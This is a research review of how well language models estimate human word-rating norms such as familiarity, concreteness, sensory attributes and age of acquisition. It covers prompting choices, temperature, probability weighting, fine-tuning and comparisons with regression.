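The log-probabilities for the first token don't show what would follow each alternative. To compute the full average, the researcher would need the probability of every possible answer, and there are 601 from 1 to 7 with two decimals. Averaging only the first tokens would treat 4.25 and 4.95 as the same number. Whole numbers avoid this problem because each one from 0 to 999 is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

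Commercial providers also limit which token probabilities a researcher can see. OpenAI typically reveals only the 5 or 20 most probable tokens, so many possible answers on a scale from 10 to 70 will be missing. The researcher can divide the weighted sum by the total probability of the answers that do appear, which changes the result little if the missing ones were very unlikely.

When log-probabilities are unavailable, researchers can ask the model several times at a temperature above 0 and take the mean. For *zucchini*, individual answers at temperature 1 would have a standard deviation of .67, so the mean of five would typically be within about .3 of 4.31. Kriegmair and Wulff found that the mean of five answers at temperature 1 matched human norms better than a single answer at temperature 0 for all ten models and all 14 norms, with an average gain of .032 in the correlation. Kello and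 colleagues saw almost no difference between the two temperatures, but they averaged ten runs with different lists at both. The gain therefore probably comes from averaging rather than from randomness.

The temperature also affects the mean. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For *zucchini*, the expected mean is 4.40 at temperature 0.6 (the setting Hagihara and Miyazawa used), 4.31 at 1 and 4.18 at 2.

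There is little reason to set the temperature above 1. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, asked three open-weight models for the first word that came to mind after a given word, and higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less typical of people. Repeated runs of a model also poorly reproduce the variation between people. At temperature 1, Qwen answered *beach* with *sand* in all 100 runs, while 47% of people gave that answer.

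### A test on English familiarity

The 2025 preprint of Conde and colleagues' guide tests many of these choices by comparing prompts on 2,545 English words that have familiarity norms in both the Glasgow dataset and the older MRC database. The two sets of human norms correlate at .80 (Spearman's ρ throughout). At its best, GPT-4o mini reached .79 with MRC and .82 with Glasgow.

| Choice | Result with GPT-4o mini |
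|---|---|
| Short prompt with no definition | Worst estimates, with unwanted text for many words |
| Word in mid-sentence, without colon or quotation marks | Correlation .12 lower |
| Asking for the word as well as the number | No difference |
| Instructions in Spanish | No harm |
| Rescaling | Worse |
| Weighting answers by their probabilities | Correlation up to .10 higher |
| Three examples: *imam* (2), *theology* (4), *fridge* (7) | Best prompt over both datasets |

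The quotation marks probably mattered because the prompt without them asked how familiar "the English {Word}" is, so for *breakfast* the question was about the English breakfast. That prompt also moved the word to the middle of the sentence, so the marks may not account for the whole .12 difference.

Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, did much worse. Its best result, from the standard prompt with weighted answers, was .20 below GPT-4o mini's result with the same method. Without the weighting, its result fell by another .30. The model's probabilities evidently contained much information that its single most probable answer did not.

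GPT-4o mini's estimates therefore correlated with each set of human norms about as strongly as the two sets correlated with each other. Both sets had been public for years, so their presence in the training data may have raised the model's correlations. The standard prompt also took its definition from the Glasgow norms, which could explain why the estimates matched those norms slightly better. Fine-tuning raised the correlations above .82, to about .9 on held-out words.

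Results for a larger vocabulary are similar. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* reports GPT-4o familiarity estimates for more than 400,000 words and phrases. These estimates correlated with different sets of human ratings at .72 to .87, about as well as the human datasets correlated with one another.

### A test on metaphors

Familiarity is fairly easy for a model trained on text to estimate, because it is closely related to how often people use a word. Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, tested harder attributes. They asked eight models about 300 two-word metaphors, such as *sharp mind*, that 164 native English speakers had rated. They sent one item per call, used few-shot prompts and averaged three runs.

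Four of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without these steps. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human norms.

| Attribute | Three models without reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, metaphor in a sentence | .58–.71 | .77 | .70–.76 |
| Familiarity, metaphor alone | .47–.61 | .67 | .55–.66 |
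| Aptness (how well *sharp* conveys a quality of the mind), in a sentence | .24–.36 | .41 | .36–.46 |
| Aptness, alone | .28–.47 | .39 | .29–.47 |
| Concreteness | .44–.49 | .59 | .45–.60 |
| Metaphoricity (metaphorical or literal) | .45–.56 | .67 | .60–.64 |
| Constituency (which word carries the metaphor) | .05–.45 | .69 | .78–.81 |

Reasoning seems to help with constituency, where the model has to break the phrase into its parts. The difference is small for familiarity, which fits Conde and colleagues' view that estimating word attributes does not require complex reasoning. But the groups contain different models, which also differ in size and training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than running one model with and without reasoning. Size alone did not explain the results, since DeepSeek, with 685 billion parameters, did not consistently outperform Qwen3-32B.

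Pissani and colleagues recommend reasoning models partly because their answers were so consistent from run to run. But a model can be consistent without being accurate. Mistral Small, which is not a reasoning model, had a reliability of .87 across its three runs on constituency, but its answers correlated with people's at .07. Reasoning also makes the weighted average less useful. After a model has written several lines arguing for a 4, the probability of 4 will often be close to 1, so averaging the answers from several complete runs is probably better.

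They also recommend few-shot examples for difficult attributes, but their own prompts already included examples, and the aptness estimates were still poor. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the aptness norms for metaphors in sentences had a reliability of .78, which allows a correlation of up to about .88.

Pissani and colleagues also compared metaphors shown alone with metaphors shown in a sentence, and found no systematic effect of context. That seems right for aptness, but for familiarity all eight models matched people better when the metaphor was in a sentence, by .06 to .19. The human raters had seen the metaphors in the same two ways, and their ratings were equally reliable both ways (.88), so it may be worth including a sentence in the prompt when the raters saw one too.

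For constituency, the models gave both a number from −3 (first word) to 3 (second word) and a category ("first", "both" or "second"). The numbers from Qwen3-Next, a reasoning model, correlated with human ratings at .81, but its categories agreed with the human ones barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of .07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Numbers look like the safer format, but the comparison was unequal because the numerical estimates were averages of three runs and the categories came from a single run. In addition, the researchers assigned the human categories themselves instead of taking them from the raters.

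### Overfitting, retired models and records

How much luck can flatter the best of several prompts depends on the number of words. With a true correlation of .8, the standard error is about .007 for 2,545 words, so choosing the best of ten prompts can't have flattered GPT-4o mini much. With 100 words it is about .036, and the best of ten equally good prompts could look .05 better than it really is. That is as large as the gain Conde and colleagues would want before adding examples. (The figure assumes that the prompts err independently. In practice they often err on the same words, which makes the bias smaller.)

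Companies also change and withdraw their models. OpenAI has ended access to GPT-4.5, so nobody can repeat the comparison in which it did worse. A successor is not a perfect replacement, even if its average correlation is just as high. Kriegmair and Wulff found that stable differences between models' estimates for particular words made up 16.9% of the variation in estimates on average, from 4.8% for valence to 34% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. A table that combines estimates from two models therefore contains word-specific differences that no overall correction will remove. Estimates from a new model need to be checked against human data before anyone relies on them, even if the same program worked with the old model.

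For each set of estimates, the researcher should record:

- the exact model version, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, and the date
- the full prompt, including any system prompt (background instructions that go with every question), and the other prompts tried
- the temperature and other settings, the number of runs and whether the estimates are weighted averages
- how many words went into each call, and in what order
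- what happened to missing or invalid answers
- the raw answers, along with a dated copy of the final table

Leaving out even one of these details can create a lot of work for other researchers. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to build on an existing set of word associations from language models, but its creators had not reported the temperature and did not supply it when asked. Rodriguez's team therefore generated 12 new datasets, with 100 runs per word in each.

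## Which word ratings an untuned model gets right

Without fine-tuning, language models usually estimate concreteness better than most other word ratings. Their estimates of arousal, iconicity and dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel) are often among the worst, and results for the senses and for parts of the body vary a lot. Researchers have attributed the poor estimates to information missing from text, disagreement among the human raters and unclear questions, but each of these explains only some cases.

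### Results by attribute

Trott's 2024 study is the usual baseline. He asked GPT-4 to estimate 24 attributes in six datasets without giving it any examples. Its estimates correlated positively with the human norms for all 24 attributes, from .39 for dominance to .86 for how similar two words are in meaning.

Later studies tested other models and kinds of items. Hagihara and Miyazawa covered 21 attributes of 695 early-learned words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models from OpenAI and Google with human ratings of about 4,442 words. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 687 English and Italian metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife".

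*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) describes human ratings of 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences. Raters judged how strongly they experience what the word refers to through six senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body), or through actions with five parts of the body. The GPT-4 estimates for these sentences come from Trott's 2024 study, so they are not a second test of the model.

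In the table, human agreement is the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. All correlations are Spearman's except the one from Chlapanis and colleagues, which is Pearson's.

| Attribute | Study | Model, year | Items | Correlation | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 999 pairs | .86 | at most .86 |
| Similarity of two verbs | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 3,500 pairs | .81 | above .81 |
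| Relatedness of two uses of a word | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 672 sentence pairs | .82 | .79 |
| Six senses, pooled | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 448 sentences | .84 | .64 |
| Senses separately | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 448 sentences | touch .75, smell .71, vision .66, hearing .66, taste .63, interoception .55 | – |
| Five body parts, pooled | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 448 sentences | .64 | .47–.50 |
| Body parts separately | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 448 sentences | hand/arm .64, torso .58, foot/leg .56, mouth/throat .56, head .45 | – |
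| Nine Glasgow attributes | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 379 ambiguous words | concreteness .81, valence .76, imageability .74, age of acquisition .72, familiarity .71, size .69, arousal .66, gender .47, dominance .39 | – |
| Iconicity | Trott | GPT-4, 2024 | 14,776 words | .59 | at most .59 |
| Valence | Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2025 | about 4,442 words | .90 | – |
| Concreteness, imageability, body–object interaction | Hagihara and Miyazawa | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models, 2026 | 695 words | above .82 | – |
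| Arousal | Hagihara and Miyazawa | the same four, 2026 | 695 words | below .45 | – |
| Average of 14 attributes | Chlapanis and colleagues | the best of 21 models, 2026 | 751 nouns | .76 | – (ceiling about .87) |
| Comprehensibility of metaphors | Mangiaterra and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | 48 English | .79 | – |
| Familiarity of metaphors | Mangiaterra and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | 170 English, 469 Italian | .61, .65 | – |
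| Imageability of metaphors | Mangiaterra and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | 50 English, 128 Italian | .37, .65 | – |

(Imageability is how easily a word brings up a mental image. Body–object interaction is how easily a person can physically interact with the thing.)

The .84 for the senses is higher than the figure for any single sense because it pools the ratings for all of them. Most words are rated higher on vision than on taste or smell, so a model that reproduced only this pattern would already score fairly well. The comparison with human agreement is still fair because Trott and Bergen pooled the human ratings in the same way.

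Agreement with human ratings of the same attribute can vary a lot between studies. For arousal, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of .66 with human ratings of ambiguous words, but none of Hagihara and Miyazawa's models reached .45 on words that young children learn. Those words may cover a narrower range of arousal, which would lower any correlation. A model may also have reversed the scale, since the human raters in these norms gave the most exciting words the lowest numbers. A reversal would fit the correlations between arousal and the age at which children learn a word, which were −.25 with GPT-4o's estimates, .25 with GPT-4o mini's and −.03 with the human ratings.

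*Psycholinguistic Word Features* compared eight models on seven attributes from the Glasgow norms and the six senses from the Lancaster norms. The models' ratings matched human ratings clearly better on the Glasgow attributes, though less well on gender and dominance than on the other five. Results also varied greatly between models. People rated *bicycle* 6.81 for concreteness and *bid* 3.42. GPT-4o gave them 7 and 2.96, while Llama 3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, gave them nearly the same rating, 4.73 and 4.50. But a bigger model is not always necessary. In Hagihara and Miyazawa's study, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and only GPT-4o mini was clearly worse.

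Metaphors are harder than single words, at least for imageability. GPT-4o's correlation of .37 for English metaphors is imprecise, since with 50 items the 95% confidence interval runs from about .1 to .6. But an earlier experiment with Italian metaphors also provides evidence that the models' imageability estimates miss something. Human imageability ratings, considered on their own, predicted the electrical response of readers' brains, while none of the models' estimates did.

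### Errors that recur

GPT-4 rates opposites as too similar. Its estimates for pairs of verbs with opposite meanings were on average 2.53 points above the human ratings, and it also overrated the similarity of other complementary pairs, such as *reap* and *sow*. Methods that infer meaning from the contexts in which words appear have long had this problem, because opposites appear in much the same contexts. For example, people write about prices that incline and prices that decline in nearly identical sentences.

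Trott also found larger errors for concrete word pairs than for abstract ones. The effect was small, with errors rising by about .15 points with each quarter of the concreteness scale, and it may be limited to similarity ratings. Xu and colleagues sorted words by concreteness into groups of 100 and found no overall tendency for models to match people worse on the more concrete groups.

A more troublesome error is that GPT-4 overestimated how related a word's different senses are in pairs such as "toast the strudel" and "toast the host". In Trott's regression, when GPT-4 rated a pair of uses 3, the expected human rating was about 3.3 if the word had the same sense in both and 2.3 if it did not. Fitting one straight line to all the estimates would not correct this, because the right correction depends on whether the sense changes.

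All four of Hagihara and Miyazawa's models had trouble with function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions. Averaged over attributes, the correlations for these words were .13 lower than for nouns and .21 lower than for verbs and adjectives. People rated *more* and *in* as more concrete than *of* and *because*, but the models put nearly all function words at the bottom of the scale. All four models also gave every function word the same estimate for taste, though it is hard to say what a better answer would be.

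Mangiaterra and colleagues found that the models made larger errors on metaphors that people rated as more familiar. People rated conventional metaphors about as highly as ordinary sentences, but the models rated them lower. The models did well on literal statements and on nonsense, so they seem to distinguish literal from figurative language more sharply than people do.

Errors can also distort the relation between two attributes, even when the estimates of each look acceptable. In the human Glasgow norms, more exciting words tend to be slightly more pleasant (r = .31). GPT-4's estimates reverse this relation (r = −.16), although its valence estimates correlated with people's at .76 and its arousal estimates at .66. Its sensory estimates preserve the relations between attributes better. Trott and Bergen found that the pattern of correlations among the 11 senses and body parts was very similar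 in GPT-4's estimates and the human ratings (r = .88, against .65 for the nine Glasgow attributes).

Hagihara and Miyazawa found a related distortion for "babiness", the degree to which people associate a word with babies. Children learn such words earlier, and babiness correlated with age of acquisition at −.29 for human ratings but −.52 for GPT-4o's estimates. They suggest this may be because the human ratings are noisier. But noise alone would shrink −.52 to −.29 only if the human ratings had a reliability of about .31, which is very low for published norms. It seems more likely that GPT-4o's estimates partly reflect how early children learn the words.

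### Is the information missing from text?

People learn what *lemon* means partly by tasting lemons, while a language model learns it mostly from text. Psychologists call the connection between words and experience *grounding*. If a lack of grounding explains models' errors, models should do worst on attributes that depend on having senses and a body.

Xu and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They used seven attributes from the Glasgow norms that do not concern a particular sense or action, plus the six senses and five body parts from the Lancaster norms. For each attribute, they correlated every model run with every human rater and compared these correlations with those between pairs of raters. The table shows how often a model's agreement with people was not significantly lower than people's agreement with each other.

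| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Other attributes | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Body parts | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Controlling for word concreteness barely changed the pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about the movements involved in using things, or that knowledge of movement depends more on actually moving.

The metaphor study shows a similar pattern but is weaker evidence. GPT-4o's familiarity estimates correlated with people's at .77 for metaphors based on mental qualities ("Parents are shields") and .60 for those based on physical ones ("Some singers are nightingales"). The correlation was higher for metaphors about objects than for those about body parts (.71 against .65), and higher for those based on motion than for those based on sound (.71 against .56). Each group had only 32 to 62 metaphors, and none of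 these differences would be statistically significant on its own. The good result for motion is also slightly at odds with the view that models understand movement least.

Several other results do not fit a simple version of the grounding explanation. Body–object interaction is about what people can do with their bodies, yet all four of Hagihara and Miyazawa's models exceeded .82 on it. In the University of Osaka's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026), Hagihara suggests this is possible because people "implicitly encode information about the world into language". Dominance ratings do not concern any sense or action, yet GPT-4 did worse on them than on ratings for any sense or body part.

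Kello and colleagues found that their four models matched human ratings better on taste than on most other senses, and worst on vision. Much of this may come from the choice of correlation. Few words have anything to do with taste, so a model can get a high Pearson's r just by picking out the foods. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* found much higher Pearson than Spearman correlations for both taste and smell, and Trott's Spearman correlations are slightly lower for taste than for vision.

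Some errors can't be explained by missing training text. People gave *lemon* 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, gave it 0.01. Any large collection of English text includes the fact that lemons have a taste. The prompt asked how much "you" experience the word by tasting, so Gemma's rating may describe the model itself, which cannot taste.

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for the missing information inside two newer Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components, some of which people can interpret. The models' sensory estimates were far below the human ceiling. Most of the best components correlated with human ratings at .6 to .8, and for some attributes the best component tracked the ratings more closely than the model's answers did. This suggests that a model can contain sensory information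 that its answers do not reflect. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to pick the best of many components. Both models also belong to one family, so the result may not apply to others.

### Do models trained on images do better?

If missing experience is the problem, training on images should help most with visual attributes. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. The first model in each pair learned from images as well as text, and the second from text alone. For each of the 18 attributes, the researchers measured how closely human ratings were related to ratings of vision. The relation was strong for imageability and very weak for taste.

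The more visual the attribute, the more the model with image training improved on its text-only counterpart. This relation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. The grounding explanation predicts this, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and the companies have disclosed little about how they trained them. Better training on text might also help most with visual attributes, since people write so much about how things look.

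*Psycholinguistic Word Features* found no advantage for models that accept images, even on vision ratings. Its most direct comparison was between two Llama models of similar size, only one of which accepts images. But Meta built that version by adding parts to a text model and leaving the text model's weights unchanged, so its answers to written questions could hardly have improved. Neither study settles whether training on images improves word ratings. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same text and add images for only one.

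### Do people disagree, or is the question unclear?

Trott and Bergen suggest that GPT-4's results may be weaker on body parts partly because those norms are less reliable. People agreed less about body parts (.47 to .50) than about the senses (.64). They also suggest that text contains less information about action than about perception.

The formulas for reliability give a rough way to choose between the two. Assuming ten raters per sentence, the minimum in the study, agreement of .64 implies a reliability of about .90 and a ceiling of .95. Agreement of .47 implies a reliability of about .80 and a ceiling of .89. If noise in the human ratings were the only difference, GPT-4's .84 for the senses should have fallen to about

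.84 × (.89 / .95) = .79

for the body parts. It actually fell to .64, so disagreement among raters probably explains only about a quarter of the drop.

Disagreement among raters better explains the low correlation for dominance. When Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with individual raters, it agreed with them about dominance and arousal more than they agreed with each other. This suggests that the low correlations for these attributes partly reflect how little people agree. Matching a single rater is a low bar, but GPT-4 fell well short of it on hearing.

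People may disagree because they have different views of a word or because they understand the question differently. Kello and colleagues favour the second explanation for disagreement about arousal, dominance and humour, the three attributes on which their models did worst. The instructions for dominance, for instance, did not make clear who or what was in control, and those for humour covered both "hilarious" and "laughable".

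To test this, they checked whether models did worse on attributes where people's ratings of the same word were more spread out. The models did, but the correlation was weak (r = −.32 for the first 11 attributes and −.36 for the senses and body parts), accounting for only 10 to 13% of the variation. The first correlation also mixes scales of five, seven and nine points, and ratings on a longer scale tend to be more spread out whatever the question. The senses and body parts were all rated from 0 to 5, which avoids this problem. In both cases, the spread does not show whether people misunderstood the question or understood it and disagreed.

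Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking clearer questions and, ideally, collecting new ratings from people who see the same wording as the model. The German familiarity study did something close to this, and its model matched the new ratings much better than it had matched the older datasets. Another option is to give the model some of the human ratings. Hagihara and Miyazawa gave their models 10 to 50% of them and tested the models on the remaining words, but saw no clear improvement. If unclear questions were the only problem, so many examples should have helped.

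Iconicity may need a different explanation, because the human raters said each word aloud before judging whether it sounded like its meaning, which a text model cannot do. Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest adding recordings or other information about sound. For the senses, Trott and Bergen say that estimates can improve substantially with fine-tuning on part of the Lancaster norms, the approach of *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026).

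## Fine-tuning on a sample of human data

Fine-tuning, which uses human ratings to change the model's weights, usually works better than putting the ratings in the prompt. When Hagihara and Miyazawa put up to half of the human ratings in the prompt, their models' estimates for the other words did not clearly improve. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 human ratings, one model's estimates of when Spanish speakers learn words matched human ratings about as well as people's ratings match each other. Fine-tuning helps less where the untuned model already does well, and part of the gain can come from learning the peculiarities of one dataset.

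### How the training works

The researcher first writes a training example for each word, with the prompt and an answer that gives the human value. In *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, the answer for *comprehensible* was "Word: comprehensible, AoA: 11.22", because people estimated that they first understood the word at age 11.22 on average.

The training software then looks up how probable the model considers the right answer. From this it calculates the loss, a measure of how far the model is from giving that answer:

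loss = −Σ ln P(token | the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer)

Suppose that 11.22 consists of three tokens (11, the decimal point and 22) and that the model gives them probabilities of .20, .99 and .02 (invented figures). The loss for the number is 1.61 + 0.01 + 3.91 = 5.53. If the model gave each token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0.

Next, the software works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

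new weight = old weight − η × (∂loss / ∂weight)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. After the step, the three probabilities might be .40, .99 and .05, which gives a loss of 3.92. The software repeats this for all the training words, usually in small batches, and may go through the whole set several times. The weights then stay fixed while the researcher asks the model about the held-out words.

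This loss compares pieces of text rather than quantities, so if the right answer starts with 11, probability the model gives to 10 counts as no better than probability it gives to 3. The model can still learn that 10 is the smaller error, because similar words in the training set have similar values.

Fine-tuning removes some of the work of writing prompts. Conde and colleagues note that the training prompt can leave out the examples, the ends of the scale and even the definition of the attribute, because the model learns these from the answers in the training data. They found that training on values with decimals seemed to make a model give fewer distinct values than the weighted averages from an untuned model. They usually keep the default settings of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Tuning takes up to several hours, and OpenAI stores the tuned model on its servers.

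A large model has billions of weights, and updating all of them takes a lot of memory. Researchers who tune an open-weight model themselves often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. They freeze the original weights and add a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B could then have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A could have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only A and B, which together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

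### Regression on word embeddings

Psychologists were extending norms to new words before chatbots existed. They took an embedding for each word, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and used words with human ratings to fit a regression:

estimate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀₀x₃₀₀

The x values come from the embedding, and fitting finds the b values that best reproduce the human ratings. Like fine-tuning, this method learns from human data and needs held-out words for testing. The regression leaves the embeddings unchanged, though, while fine-tuning can change how the model processes a word. Fine-tuning also works for phrases and sentences, whereas a classic word embedding gives *table* the same numbers in "wooden table" and "data table". However, the regression takes almost no computation, produces estimates on a continuous scale and gives the same result every time.

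Regression, the older method, is still competitive with language models. In their study of German norms, Conde and colleagues compared few-shot estimates from GPT-4o mini with regression estimates that Köper and Schulte im Walde had made for 350,000 words. The two methods did about equally well on concreteness and valence, and regression did slightly better on arousal. But regression had an advantage, because Köper and Schulte im Walde had fitted it to some of the same human ratings used to test both methods. It would be fairer to compare a fine-tuned model with a regression fitted to exactly the same training words.

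### Age of acquisition in three languages

*Combining the power of large language models with finetuning* (Sendín, Conde and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to estimate the age at which people learn Spanish words. Without fine-tuning, its estimates correlated with the average human ratings at .75 (Spearman's ρ), compared with .85 between people. Fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings raised the correlation to about .85, and adding more training words improved it only slightly. Conde and colleagues confirm that the improvement from fine-tuning extended to words outside the training set.

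Sendín and colleagues describe the human figure of .85 as agreement between individual raters, but the English study describes it as the correlation between different Spanish norming studies. The second description seems more likely, since two people rarely agree so closely about when they learned a word. Correlation between studies is also a higher standard than agreement between individuals. Still, if two equally reliable datasets correlate at .85, a model could correlate with either at up to √.85 = .92, so the tuned model may have had room to improve.

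The English study used 2,000 ratings from the norms Kuperman and colleagues published in 2012. Across 17,680 words, the correlation with those norms was .82 without fine-tuning and .89 with it, so R² rose from .67 to .79. Conde and colleagues say in their guide that this was not much of an improvement, which is fair for a rise of .07 in the correlation, but the unexplained variation fell by more than a third, from 33% to 21%.

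Some of this gain may not come from fine-tuning. The untuned estimates came from GPT-4o and the tuned ones from the newer GPT-4.1, because the researchers' university withdrew access to GPT-4o during the study. The comparison also seems to include some of the training words, at most 11% of the total.

A stricter test used the same team's new ratings of when people could first read and write each word, which were unpublished when the researchers collected the untuned estimates. Across 10,925 words, fine-tuning raised the correlation only from .69 to .71 for reading and from .72 to .75 for writing. A smaller gain is expected because the raters answered a different question from the one in the training set, but it still suggests that much of the improvement on the 2012 norms was specific to those norms.

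Fine-tuning also did not make the estimates better predictors of behaviour overall. Word frequency and length accounted for 53.4% of the variation in lexical decision times. Adding either the human age-of-acquisition norms or the untuned estimates explained another 1.6 percentage points, while adding the tuned estimates explained another 1.1. For response accuracy, the tuned estimates and the human norms each added 4.3 points, and the untuned estimates added 3.9. These differences are small, but they show that estimates can move closer to a norm without becoming more useful for a researcher's purpose.

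For German, the untuned estimates from GPT-4o mini correlated at .84 with one set of human ratings and .71 with another. When Conde and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 words from the first set, its estimates improved. The untuned correlation of .84 is no lower than the untuned result for English. This casts some doubt on the common assumption that English needs less fine-tuning because models see so much English text, or because its norms may already be in the training data. The quality and range of the human ratings probably matter as well as the language.

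### Familiarity in English

The familiarity test in Conde and colleagues' 2025 preprint shows more directly how much a model learns about one dataset. They randomly split their 2,545 words into 1,500 for training and 1,045 for testing. They then trained GPT-4o mini three times on the same words, once each with human values from the Glasgow norms, the MRC norms and the average of both. The table shows how much each version improved on the untuned model.

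| Human values used in training | Gain on the Glasgow norms | Gain on the MRC norms |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | .10 | .04 |
| MRC | .03 | .09 |
| Average of both | .09 | .08 |

Both datasets measure familiarity and the test words were the same, but training on the MRC norms produced only about a third of the gain on the Glasgow norms that training on the Glasgow norms did. Training on the Glasgow norms produced less than half of the gain on the MRC norms that training on the MRC norms did. The rest of the gain presumably reflects differences in the instructions, the raters or how they used the scale. Testing a tuned model only on held-out words from its training dataset will therefore tend to overestimate how well it captures the attribute in general.

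Training on the average gave the best balance, with correlations of about .9 with both datasets. That is higher than the correlation of .80 between the datasets themselves, but it does not mean that the model is better than people at judging familiarity. If two datasets correlate at .80, their average correlates with each of them at

√[(1 + .80) / 2] = .95

simply because it lies between them. The tuned model came close to that average without quite reaching it.

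Llama 3.1-8B gained far more from fine-tuning. Its Pearson correlation rose by .22 with the Glasgow norms and .30 with the MRC norms, which left it only slightly behind the tuned GPT-4o mini. The gap was large enough before fine-tuning to justify using the commercial model, but the case for the open-weight Llama is now much stronger.

In German, fine-tuning on 2,000 words changed the familiarity estimates little for the kinds of words that psychologists usually study. Unexpectedly, the tuned model gave low estimates to misspelled but still recognisable words, which the untuned model tended to rate highly. This is useful for cleaning long word lists taken from real texts, which contain many errors. Conde and colleagues also report that the tuned familiarity estimates predicted people's performance in lexical decision and vocabulary tests better than word frequency did.

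### Lexical decision times and the number of training items

People often write about how lemons taste but rarely about how many milliseconds it takes to recognise the word *lemon*, so a language model has little text to draw on when a researcher asks it to estimate that time. Kello and colleagues had this problem with naming times, a related measure that their models estimated poorly. Conde and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be particularly helpful for such measures.

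Martínez, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert tried this in 2025 with lexical decision times from a megastudy, an experiment that covers a very large number of words. According to the guide, they got useful times from GPT-4o mini after training it on human times for 3,000 words. The method could supply times for the tens of thousands of words that a full megastudy would otherwise have to test. It could also help with groups who are too hard to reach for a megastudy, or show in advance which words would make an experiment most informative.

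The number of training words needed is uncertain. The published guide gives 3,000, while the preprint gives 3,000 in one place and 5,000 in another. Both figures could be right if 3,000 words gave usable estimates and the fit kept improving up to 5,000, but the guide does not explain the difference. For a similar study, it would be safer to plan for 5,000.

It is also important to compare the tuned model with simpler predictors. In the English age-of-acquisition study, word frequency and length explained 53.4% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of .73. A tuned model that reached .73 on the same words would be no more accurate than these two measures, which anyone can look up or count. The benchmark depends on the words, because frequency and length explained only 41.8% of the variance, a correlation of .65, in a smaller set of about 10,000 mostly easy words.

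Predicting average response times takes more training words than predicting ratings because response times are noisier. If a norm has a reliability of R, the variance of the noise is (1 − R)/R times the variance of the true values. That ratio is .11 for a reliability of .9 and .67 for a reliability of .6. In a simple regression where this noise was the only source of error, the less reliable norm would need six times as many words for equally precise results. Collecting more responses per word would reduce the noise, so adding new words is not always the best use of a fixed budget.

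For ratings, 1,500 to 2,000 words have usually been enough, and for memorability, 625 sentences were enough. A researcher can check whether a sample is large enough by fine-tuning on, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 items and testing each resulting model on the same held-out items. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 items barely improves the results, more items of the same kind are unlikely to help.

### The senses, and what carries over

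Models that have not been fine-tuned often estimate sensory and movement norms poorly. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on human ratings can correct this, and whether the improvement carries over to attributes, languages and tasks not covered in training.

The researchers chose 3,930 pairs of English and Dutch words with the same meaning, and used 2,358 pairs for training and 1,572 for testing. They trained three versions of GPT-4o mini:

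- The English version learned from ratings of all six senses and five body parts, which made 25,938 training examples.
- The Dutch version learned from ratings of the six senses only, with 14,148 examples.
- The question version learned from 800 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as what things look or sound like, and saw no ratings.

Because they divided the words by pair, a version trained in one language had not seen translations of the test words in the other.

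For their main measure, they calculated how much the rating profiles differed between the words in each of the test set's roughly 1.2 million pairs. They then correlated the model's differences with the human ones. A model scores well if it rates *lemon* much like *vinegar* and very differently from *thunder*, even if its individual ratings are too high or too low.

| Model | English words, all 11 attributes | Dutch words, six senses |
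|---|---|---|
| Untuned | .19 | .13 |
| Trained on English ratings | .72 | .64 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | .58 | .72 |

Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the other language, although training in the same language worked better.

The English version's correlation with human ratings was above .8 for seven of the 11 attributes. The correlation for touch rose from .32 to .83, but taste rose only from .36 to .56, and smell also gained relatively little. The researchers point out that people rated most words below 1 for taste and smell, which leaves the model little variation to learn from.

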